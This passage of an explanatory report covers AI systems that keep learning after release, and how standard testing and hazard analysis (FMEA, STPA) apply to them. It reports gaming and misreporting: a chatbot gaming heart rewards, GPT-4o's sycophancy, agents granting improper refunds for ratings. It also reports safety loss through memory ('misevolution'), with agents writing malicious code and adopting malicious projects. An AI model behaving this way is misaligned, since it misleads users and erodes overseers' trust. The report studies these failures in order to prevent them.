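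Recommendation systems provide better evidence. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict users' reactions, and the main model can exploit its mistakes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared a reward model with direct feedback from users of its recommender. Direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for the reward model, and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.505%. Using direct feedback removes one source of error, but it doesn't show whether people were glad to have watched for longer.

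Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train the chatbot. They trained three versions, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

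| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average reply to have received one, and the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts were given the most weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish, and its score for helpfulness fell by 16%. Real users still gave this version, which gamed its reward, more hearts than either of the others. Most of the extra hearts probably came from its warmer tone rather than its farewells, though Han and colleagues did not separate the two. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would have learned this flaw, because the flaw was in what the hearts measured. Only about one message in a thousand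 receives a heart, so the data did not capture most of the people who found the goodbyes irritating.

Users also cannot penalise a failure they do not see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted, in 127 simulated runs of up to a year. In an online shop, where the simulated customer knew whether the purchase was right, a judge that read customers' reactions carefully kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks, though their performance later declined. In a customer-service test, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the final result tended to be worse when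 failures made up a larger share of the accepted attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81).

Cursor's claim is therefore reasonable for bugs that a programmer finds within the hour, but much weaker for a security hole that nobody notices for months, and weaker still for legal advice. Maria gave her letter five stars on the evening she received it, weeks before a court could tell her that the deadline was wrong. Some users also have bad intentions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) improves models by training them on raw conversations, but its method alone cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

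### Losing safeguards without an attacker

A system can also become less safe even when nobody games or attacks it. Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution". They tested for it with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and simulated conversations, so none of their figures comes from real customers.

To study changes to a model's weights, the researchers had a model set itself programming problems and learn from solving them. They trained two versions of a small model for 200 steps and gave each version 400 harmful requests after every ten steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The training used no user feedback, so the experiment is better evidence about self-training than about a loop like Cursor's.

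A system's memory can make it less safe even when its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, and kept the weights fixed throughout. The agent worked through 50 real software problems three times and wrote down strategies based on its experience. The researchers then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious software, with and without those notes. It refused 159 of the requests (99.4%) without the notes and 87 (54.4%) with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% without the notes to 20.6% with them.

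In this comparison, the notes also made the prompt longer and came with an added instruction to learn from earlier successes, so the content of the memories may not explain the whole drop. A mostly separate team based in Harbin controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one set of web-browsing tasks, the share of harmful requests GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51% with the memories, but only to 38% when the team replaced them with extra instructions of the same length.

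Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of such memories, since a record of completed tasks has many examples of how to get things done and hardly any of when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the effect worse, and the models had not recovered after 800 steps. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related process in which a system that keeps the memories associated with success gradually loses those that hold a safety constraint. The tenant chatbot, for example, could lose a note reading "ask which city the tenant lives in before giving a deadline", because it earns no stars, and keep notes about cheerful letters instead.

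### A sudden collapse, and a workflow that looked harmless

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. One model played the customer, another played the agent, and a third scored each reply. The scores went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe answers jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund in the preceding ten rounds and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

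This simulation is a vivid illustration but weak evidence, because with only ten queries, each changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points. The scoring was also artificial. Under the instructions printed in the paper's appendix, which concern the sale of a drone, the evaluator gives high marks only if the agent lies about the product. Few real customers would score an agent that way, though many would give five stars for a refund they were not owed. The simulation does show that decline need not be gradual. A firm that checked its chatbot at round 50 would have seen no trend to warn it of the later decline.

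A workflow change that looks harmless can make an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one case, an automatic method spent 20 rounds improving how an agent wrote code and settled on producing three drafts and choosing one. Refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and a refusal has little detail. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the drop. If each draft independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always prefers a draft with code in it, the system refuses only when all three drafts do, which happens about 5% of the time (0.363³ ≈ 0.048). Real drafts are not independent, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, but selecting drafts this way would still reduce refusals.

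To test tools, Shao and colleagues had agents solve one task and then a similar but more security-sensitive one. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe because the agent had either written a flawed tool or used a sound one carelessly. The agents did even worse at judging other people's code. When the researchers inserted malicious code into popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused to adopt the projects only 7.3% of the time.

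### Newer models and partial repairs

In February 2026 the same Shanghai laboratory repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with the original study, so the replication isn't independent. In the customer-service cases, ten of the eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave unsafe answers at least 90% of the time when they had a memory of past successes, and almost never without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested (sales, service, medicine and finance). Each field had only about ten cases. The researchers also wrote the memories to make the bad choice look successful, so the results measure how easily a misleading history sways a model, not how often such a history arises. Claude's result suggests that the weakness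 isn't inevitable, although the same model adopted malicious outside code in 86% of trials.

Liu and colleagues also found a case in which learning from others did no damage. They let agents that could rewrite their own standing instructions spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. Ten attacks succeeded against the weakest model, compared with 16 before, and the other three models also improved slightly. This is probably because about a third of Moltbook's most popular posts were about safety. What a system learns depends on who it interacts with, as Tay's developers found on Twitter.

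Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each of the four parts.

| Part | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A short round of safety training afterwards | Safe responses to harmful requests | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals of requests for malicious software | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | An instruction to assess outside code and refuse it if unsafe | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code | 7.3% | 69.0% |
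| Workflow | An instruction to consider safety when choosing a draft | Refusals of requests for malicious software | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Even with the remedies for weights, memory and workflow, the system was less safe than before it changed. Liu and colleagues found that reminders had inconsistent effects on the newer models. One reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to 0% in the sales cases but left them at 100% in the service cases. Two other models gave unsafe answers about sales more often when reminded.

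Changing what the memory holds has a stronger effect. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside completed tasks, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. A chatbot with such examples in its memory might refuse to discuss withholding rent even with tenants who are entitled to do so. In tests for *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memory, but doing so also discards anything useful the system had learned. Separately, developers can limit the updates themselves, for example by testing each one before it takes effect.

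### Further training by outsiders

The same effects can occur when outsiders train a modifiable system further. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Shao and colleagues suggest that this makes the refusal training shallow and easy to weaken. For example, further training on housing law moves the model's weights towards good answers about housing. Nothing in that material rewards the model for refusing, so its tendency to refuse can weaken even if nobody intends it. An outsider can also deliberately choose material that weakens this tendency, and no safeguard that exists only in published weights can prevent that.

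Even a small share of flawed material in the new training data may also make a model less honest. Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with flawed medical answers, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs on other subjects. When only 1% of the mixture was flawed, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. The study compared these models with their versions before any further training, so part of the rise may come from the further training itself rather than the flawed answers.

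Many outsiders train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works alongside the original ones. This makes the change easier to undo. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* mentions Safe LoRA, a method that reduces the loss of safety from training an adapter, but describes it as limited unless the organisation also records where the adapter came from, when it is active and how to switch it off. If the housing charity adapts its chatbot this way, it should test the result on honesty and on refusing harmful requests as well as on court deadlines, even if its case notes cover only housing.

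## What do standard software methods miss?

Software firms' standard methods for checking a product before release and repairing it afterwards suit a program whose behaviour changes only when a programmer edits it. Systems that learn after release undermine several of the assumptions behind these methods, although many are still useful.

### The ordinary sequence

Suppose the firm behind the tenant chatbot also sells a deadline calculator, a small conventional program. A tenant enters the date on an eviction notice, and the program gives the last day to reply to the court. The firm begins with a specification, a document that states what the program must do. In this invented case, the program must count ten days from the date on the notice and move any deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day.

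| Step | What the firm does | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writes down the counting rule | Somebody can state the correct behaviour in advance |
| Verification | Checks the program's answers for 500 dates against a lawyer's | Tenants will use the same program that the firm checked |
| Validation | Watches tenants use the program to see whether it meets their needs | Tenants and courts will be much the same after release |
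| Regression tests | Repeats old tests after each change | The firm can tell which parts the change might have affected |
| Beta test | Gives a nearly finished version to outside volunteers | The volunteers will notice faults and report them |
| Patch | Finds the faulty line, corrects it and sends out the repair | The fault has a location, and the repair causes no new ones |

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, reduces verification to "did we build the system right" and validation to "did we build the right system?" The calculator could pass verification on all 500 dates and still fail validation, because tenants type in the day they opened the letter instead of the date printed on it.

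Careful engineers have always allowed for a change affecting parts they did not edit. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, warns in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (section on changes, reproduced by ComplianceOnline) that a small local change can have a significant effect on the whole system. It says that after any change the developer should work out how far the effects could reach, then run regression tests on the unchanged parts that are vulnerable. This is manageable for the calculator, because a new list of public holidays could upset the rule about weekends but is unlikely to affect the page that prints the result.

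### Released versions that do not stay fixed

The firm retrains the tenant chatbot every night, so verification covers a version that users will soon stop seeing. A developer knows when it has made a change, but outsiders may not. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT's models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios, and graders scored good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user, and bad behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, with the same scenarios and the same model name, the good outweighed the bad by a similar margin. The name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", gave users reason to expect changes but did not show when the model changed.

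Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can behave differently in the finished product than it does in tests. Testers usually reach a model through its API, the channel that other programs use, whereas the public uses a website or app that may add filters and further instructions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Tests through the API can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held with either grader's scores.

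### Behaviour that nobody can fully write down

The firm can write down a rule for a deadline, but not for a good letter to a judge. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an influential paper, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google point out that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. The firm can still state some requirements in a sentence, such as never revealing another tenant's address. For the rest, it can only collect examples of good and bad letters, and a model that does well on them may do badly on a case unlike any of them.

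### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues call a further difficulty "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so the weight that training gives each one depends on all the others. Suppose the firm builds a small model to rank tenants' cases by urgency, using their arrears and the number of payments they have missed. If many tenants start to leave the arrears box blank, retraining will make the model rely more on missed payments, which changes the ranking even for tenants who filled in every box. Changes to the training settings or the choice of data have the same kind of effect.

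Correctly fixing a bug can still do harm. Suppose a model ranks tenants by need, and a bug halves the rent arrears it receives. Training compensates by doubling the weight on that input, so a tenant who owes $1,000 is ranked correctly (2 × $500 = $1,000). If an engineer then fixes the bug without retraining the model, the same tenant counts as owing $2,000 (2 × $1,000) and moves ahead of people in greater need. The fix would pass verification because the input is now correct.

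Regression testing, as the FDA describes it, relies on the developer being able to list the parts of the software that a change might have affected. When a model's weights all change together, any answer might be affected, so the developer can no longer make such a list.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. No test score had dropped sharply, and the increase did not seem alarming at first. A few model versions later, engineers noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They compared answers from training and found that a reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The reward applied only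 to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew almost as fast, in relative terms, in answers without that personality.

The fault had a cause, but no engineer could have fixed it by correcting one line of the model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. Engineers could search for the word "goblin", but they would have no such word to search for if the tenant chatbot became slightly too confident about withholding rent.

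### What a test leaves out

A firm also has to decide how much of the world around a model to include in its tests. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for designers who leave too much out. Its main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing if released before trial.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they test the software without the people who act on its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool recommends jail for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. Judges follow it exactly for one group, but in the other they also jail 10 of the 70 people it recommends releasing. The court then jails 30% of one group and 40% of the other, even though the tool treats the groups equally.

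The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting with different needs, such as applying a method for choosing job applicants to defendants. An employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour, but a court that wrongly labels a defendant dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail. The tenant chatbot would have a milder version of this problem if a charity in another city adopted it.

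The formalism trap is the mistake of replacing an idea with a formula that only partly captures it. For example, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so measuring outcomes alone cannot distinguish them.

The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Courts sentence offenders for several reasons, including rehabilitation and protecting the public from dangerous people. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness but none for the prospect of rehabilitation may gradually come to base sentences mainly on dangerousness. Finally, designers can fall into the solutionism trap by assuming that the answer must be software. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, and would need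 no score for them.

Selbst and colleagues recommend considering the traps in roughly the reverse order, so that a team asks whether to build the tool before asking how. Frozen software can fall into all five traps, but a learning system also learns from the changes it has caused. If tenants discover that dramatic wording gets them a stronger letter, their exaggerations become training data, and a validation study done before release no longer describes the chatbot's users.

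### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

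OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company ran its usual checks on the combined model.

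| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | No reason to stop the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model, judged partly by feel | Some thought that it "felt" slightly off |

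None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and accounts differ on whether anyone raised it. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

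OpenAI says its testers sensed a problem they could not name, but the newspaper reports that they did name it and the company launched the model anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back every day.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

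That version, called GG, dated from late March and also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before launch and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have blocked HH because of the testers' unease.

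### What better tests would have caught

A sycophancy test would probably have exposed the problem. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". One type of test starts with a question the model answers correctly. The tester then objects, perhaps citing an invented source, and records how often the model abandons its answer.

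Such a test needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the previous version. If OpenAI had accepted any model no more sycophantic than GG, it would have treated GG's flattery as normal. Small increases in sycophancy, each within the margin of error, could also add up over several versions without failing any comparison.

It's also uncertain how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models through three sycophancy tests at successive stages of training. Before training on people's preferences between answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Removing the ratings from the reward would therefore not make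 a model candid. But these models learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from live ratings by ChatGPT's users, so the new reward signal may still have caused the flattery people noticed that weekend.

Longer tests would catch differences that tests of single replies miss. Kirgis and colleagues found that on the website GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often over a whole conversation. GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation went on, when the simulated user was likely to need it most.

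No test of the model alone, however long, can show how a month of daily praise affects a particular person, because that also depends on the person's health, friends and circumstances. OpenAI also could not have learned from such a test what people would use the model for. The company admitted that many had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem either, because the flaw was in what users' reactions measured, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot.

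### Accidents in which every part works

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. Accident specialists have known for decades that a system can fail even when every component meets its specification. When Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, for example, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification covered, and no certification covered how pilots and automation worked together, so the pilots were blamed.

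Some of the supposedly new problems also have precedents. In one example of the portability trap, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Conventional software can also fail because of new data, as when a badly formatted update to the data that a popular security program used for scanning stopped computers around the world.

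The GPT-4o update fits this pattern. The thumbs ratings recorded what users liked, training increased the reward, and the A/B test correctly showed that people came back. The harm came from the combination, and from OpenAI's decision to trust the numbers over its testers. Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that little is new. Engineers who redesign an aircraft can usually trace how one part affects another, but OpenAI took months to trace the goblins. An aircraft's controls also don't change overnight in response to passengers' ratings. Safety engineering explains why component tests are insufficient, but it doesn't provide a way to find out which of a model's answers changed after last night's training.

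Its lessons about organisations transfer more easily. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large websites running while their software constantly changes. Its central tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that managers accept in advance. For example, a service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Once those minutes are used up, the team delays new features. Managers can overrule the limit, but they must then explain their decision in a written review.

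The budget works because managers commit to it before there is pressure to launch. OpenAI's testers were free to object to HH, but nobody had agreed beforehand to be bound by their objections. A similar budget for sycophancy could set a maximum score and bind the company to it. It would be harder to defend, though, because an outage drives users away, while flattery had brought them back. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside the firm, for instance through regulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

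### Which practices carry over

Version control, which records every change so that a team can see or restore any earlier state, matters even more for a learning system, but it has to cover more than code. For each checkpoint, the firm behind the tenant chatbot should save the weights, the training data, the reward function, the system prompt, the tools and the stored memories. Sculley and colleagues also suggest freezing a copy of any input that comes from another changing system and using that copy until someone has vetted the new version. The drawback is that the frozen copy goes out of date.

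The record should also include the reasons for changes. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools save old versions automatically, but that developers seldom document decisions about goals as carefully. If somebody doubles the weight on tenants' star ratings, an investigator will want to know who did it and what they hoped to achieve.

Outside researchers also need fixed versions of a model. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the latest dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has made available is from November 2024. Researchers therefore can't repeat their tests on the later versions that people used in ChatGPT in 2025.

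Regression suites remain useful if the firm treats the results as rates. A deadline calculator gives the same answer every time, so one wrong date proves a fault, but a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose yesterday's checkpoint gave the right deadline 99% of the time and tonight's does so only 97% of the time, tripling the wrong dates. Tonight's checkpoint would still have about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of answering 20 independent test questions correctly. With 100 questions, that chance falls to about 5%, but even yesterday's better checkpoint would get them all right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The firm therefore needs to ask many questions and allow a few errors, with the limit set before it sees the results. It should also keep adding questions as it finds new faults.

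Rollback limited the damage from HH to a few days, but it restores only what the firm has saved and chosen to restore. If the firm brings back last week's weights, the chatbot's memory may still contain notes made since then, and tenants will already have sent this week's letters. A fault can also persist in the training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5 because the company had reused text written by earlier models.

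People also grow used to a particular version of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company brought the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. A firm that plans to rely on rollback should therefore choose the version it would return to before each release, run the current tests on it, and work out what users would lose in the switch.

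## How can developers find possible harms?

Developers can't test for a harm until somebody thinks of it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Similarly, the firm behind the tenant chatbot could check court deadlines every night and never look at the court's waiting list. Engineers and standards bodies have several methods of searching for harms in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a system's parts and how each could fail. System-theoretic process analysis starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. An impact assessment starts with the people the system may affect.

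### Scoring the ways a part can fail

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. The analyst lists everything the system has to do. For each function she writes down how it could go wrong (the failure mode), what the effect would be, what might cause it and how anyone would notice. She then scores the failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for likelihood of occurrence (O) and for difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

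RPN = S × O × D

The team deals with the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues describe a detection scale that rises with the likelihood of detection, but engineers normally run it the other way. Otherwise a fault that nobody could see would get the lowest priority. With invented scores, part of an FMEA for the tenant chatbot might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
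|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the deadline for replying to the court | Applies an outdated rule to one type of notice | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Keep tenants' conversations apart | Shows one tenant's address to another | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Put the new checkpoint on the website | The checkpoint fails to load | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The ranking is sensible, but Kaplan and Garrick's objection to "probability times consequence" also applies to it. A rare fault that could make a tenant lose her home (10 × 2 × 3) gets the same score, 60, as a page that often loads slowly (2 × 10 × 3). The scores can also be little more than guesses. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with some ethical concerns you cannot tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%.

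A bigger gap in FMEA is that it can miss harms that arise when no part fails. While the chatbot drifted into encouraging tenants to withhold rent, the website recorded every star correctly, the tenants rated honestly, the training job raised the reward as its programmers intended, and the new checkpoint loaded on time. An analyst could add "stars do not reflect accuracy" to the table only if she had already thought of it, because nothing in the procedure would lead her to it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) credits the safety engineer Nancy Leveson with the insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start without any part failing.

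The functions of a large model are also hard to list because, as another interviewee pointed out, they are spread through the model without clear boundaries. FMEA therefore suits the conventional parts of the chatbot, such as the login page or the program that removes names from conversations, better than the model itself.

### Working back from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of Leveson's work on accidents. It has four steps, which the analyst repeats as the design changes. The invented example below applies all four steps to the tenant chatbot. It uses the definitions that *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives for software that contains machine learning.

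The analyst begins with losses, which are events that someone with a stake in the system wants to avoid. For each loss, she looks for a hazard that could lead to it. She then restates the hazard as a constraint, a requirement that prevents the hazard as long as the system meets it.

| Group | Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A tenant loses her home or her money | The chatbot gives wrong legal advice to someone who can still act on it | The chatbot must not state a deadline or a right that is wrong for the tenant's city and notice |
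| Training-data subjects | Strangers learn about a person's private life | A checkpoint can repeat details that identify somebody | No released checkpoint may reveal such details to another user |
| Third parties | Landlords go without rent they are owed, and other tenants wait months for a hearing | The court receives many groundless defences at once | The chatbot must not draft a defence unless the tenant's answers show grounds for it |

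The constraint in the bottom row covers only groundless defences. A surge of sound defences would also lengthen the queue, but those tenants would be using their rights, and the remedy would be more clerks.

Developers next draw the control structure. A controller is anything that enforces a constraint, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Each controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it.

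| Controller | What it does | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's engineers | Choose the reward signal; can stop the training | Average ratings, traffic, complaints |
| The nightly training job | Changes the chatbot's weights | The day's conversations and stars |
| The charity's caseworkers | Correct letters before tenants send them | The letters they have time to read |
| The tenant | Sends the letter or withholds rent | The chatbot's answer, and weeks later the court's decision |
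| The housing court | Rules on defences and schedules hearings | The papers that people file |

In safety engineering, a controller's process model is the information it has about the process it controls. The training job's process model is the day's ratings. If answers that recommend withholding rent average 4.6 stars and other answers average 4.1, the job makes the recommendation more likely, even if every one of those answers is wrong. The ratings come only from tenants, mostly within minutes of the answer. Maria's brother and her landlord give no ratings. The court learns which defences were groundless, but the diagram shows no feedback from the court to the firm.

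### What the nightly training could do wrong

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are actions, or failures to act, that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions. Hong and colleagues check every action against six possibilities, which STPA's usual list groups into four. Here is the result for the nightly update of the weights.

| Possibility | Unsafe action by the training job | Group at risk |
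|---|---|---|
| Absent | Leaves an old deadline in place after the law changes, because the ratings contain no sign of the change | Users |
| Incorrect | Strengthens advice to withhold rent among tenants who have no right to do so | Users and third parties |
| Incorrect | Trains on a conversation that describes the illness of a tenant's brother | Training-data subjects |
| Mistimed | Treats a rating as final weeks before the court rules | Users |
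| Out of order | Trains on conversations before another program has removed the names | Training-data subjects |
| Too long | Goes on rewarding the same defence after the court has fallen behind | Third parties |
| Cut short | Crashes after processing one city's conversations, and the half-trained checkpoint goes live | Users in other cities |

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. In the example of the wrong advice about rent, a tenant who gave five stars in relief and then loses in court is unlikely to change the rating, so the system gets the same reward for good and bad advice. The firm could pay a housing lawyer to score a sample of answers each week and let those scores override the tenants' ratings.

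In the scenario for Maria's brother, the program that removes names and addresses leaves in "he has been off work with his kidneys since March" because the sentence contains neither. He also cannot complain about a conversation he does not know about. Keeping conversations about other people's health out of the training data would help, but it would also remove some useful examples.

Each letter to the court may help the tenant who sends it, but the delay affects people whose experience isn't included in the star ratings. A court clerk who notices the same wording in many letters would not know which firm to ring. The firm could give the court a telephone number and authorise the engineer who answers to suspend training the same day.

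These remedies add new controllers, which can also fail. Hong and colleagues found that their plan for a monitoring dashboard was naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep responding to its alerts. Similarly, the housing lawyer might be on holiday the week the deadline changes. The analyst therefore adds her to the control structure and repeats the last two steps.

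STPA found the withheld rent without assuming that any part would break, but its results depend on what the analyst includes in the diagram. If the firm had left out the court, the analysis would have had no third parties to protect. People whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed expected this difficulty, and one warned that a diagram of control loops replaces social life with proxies that are bound to be insufficient. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the firm has to do that before it decides what to fix first.

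### Starting from the people affected

Developers can't use FMEA or STPA to establish whether a product is good for society. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but the objection to automating that judgement would remain.

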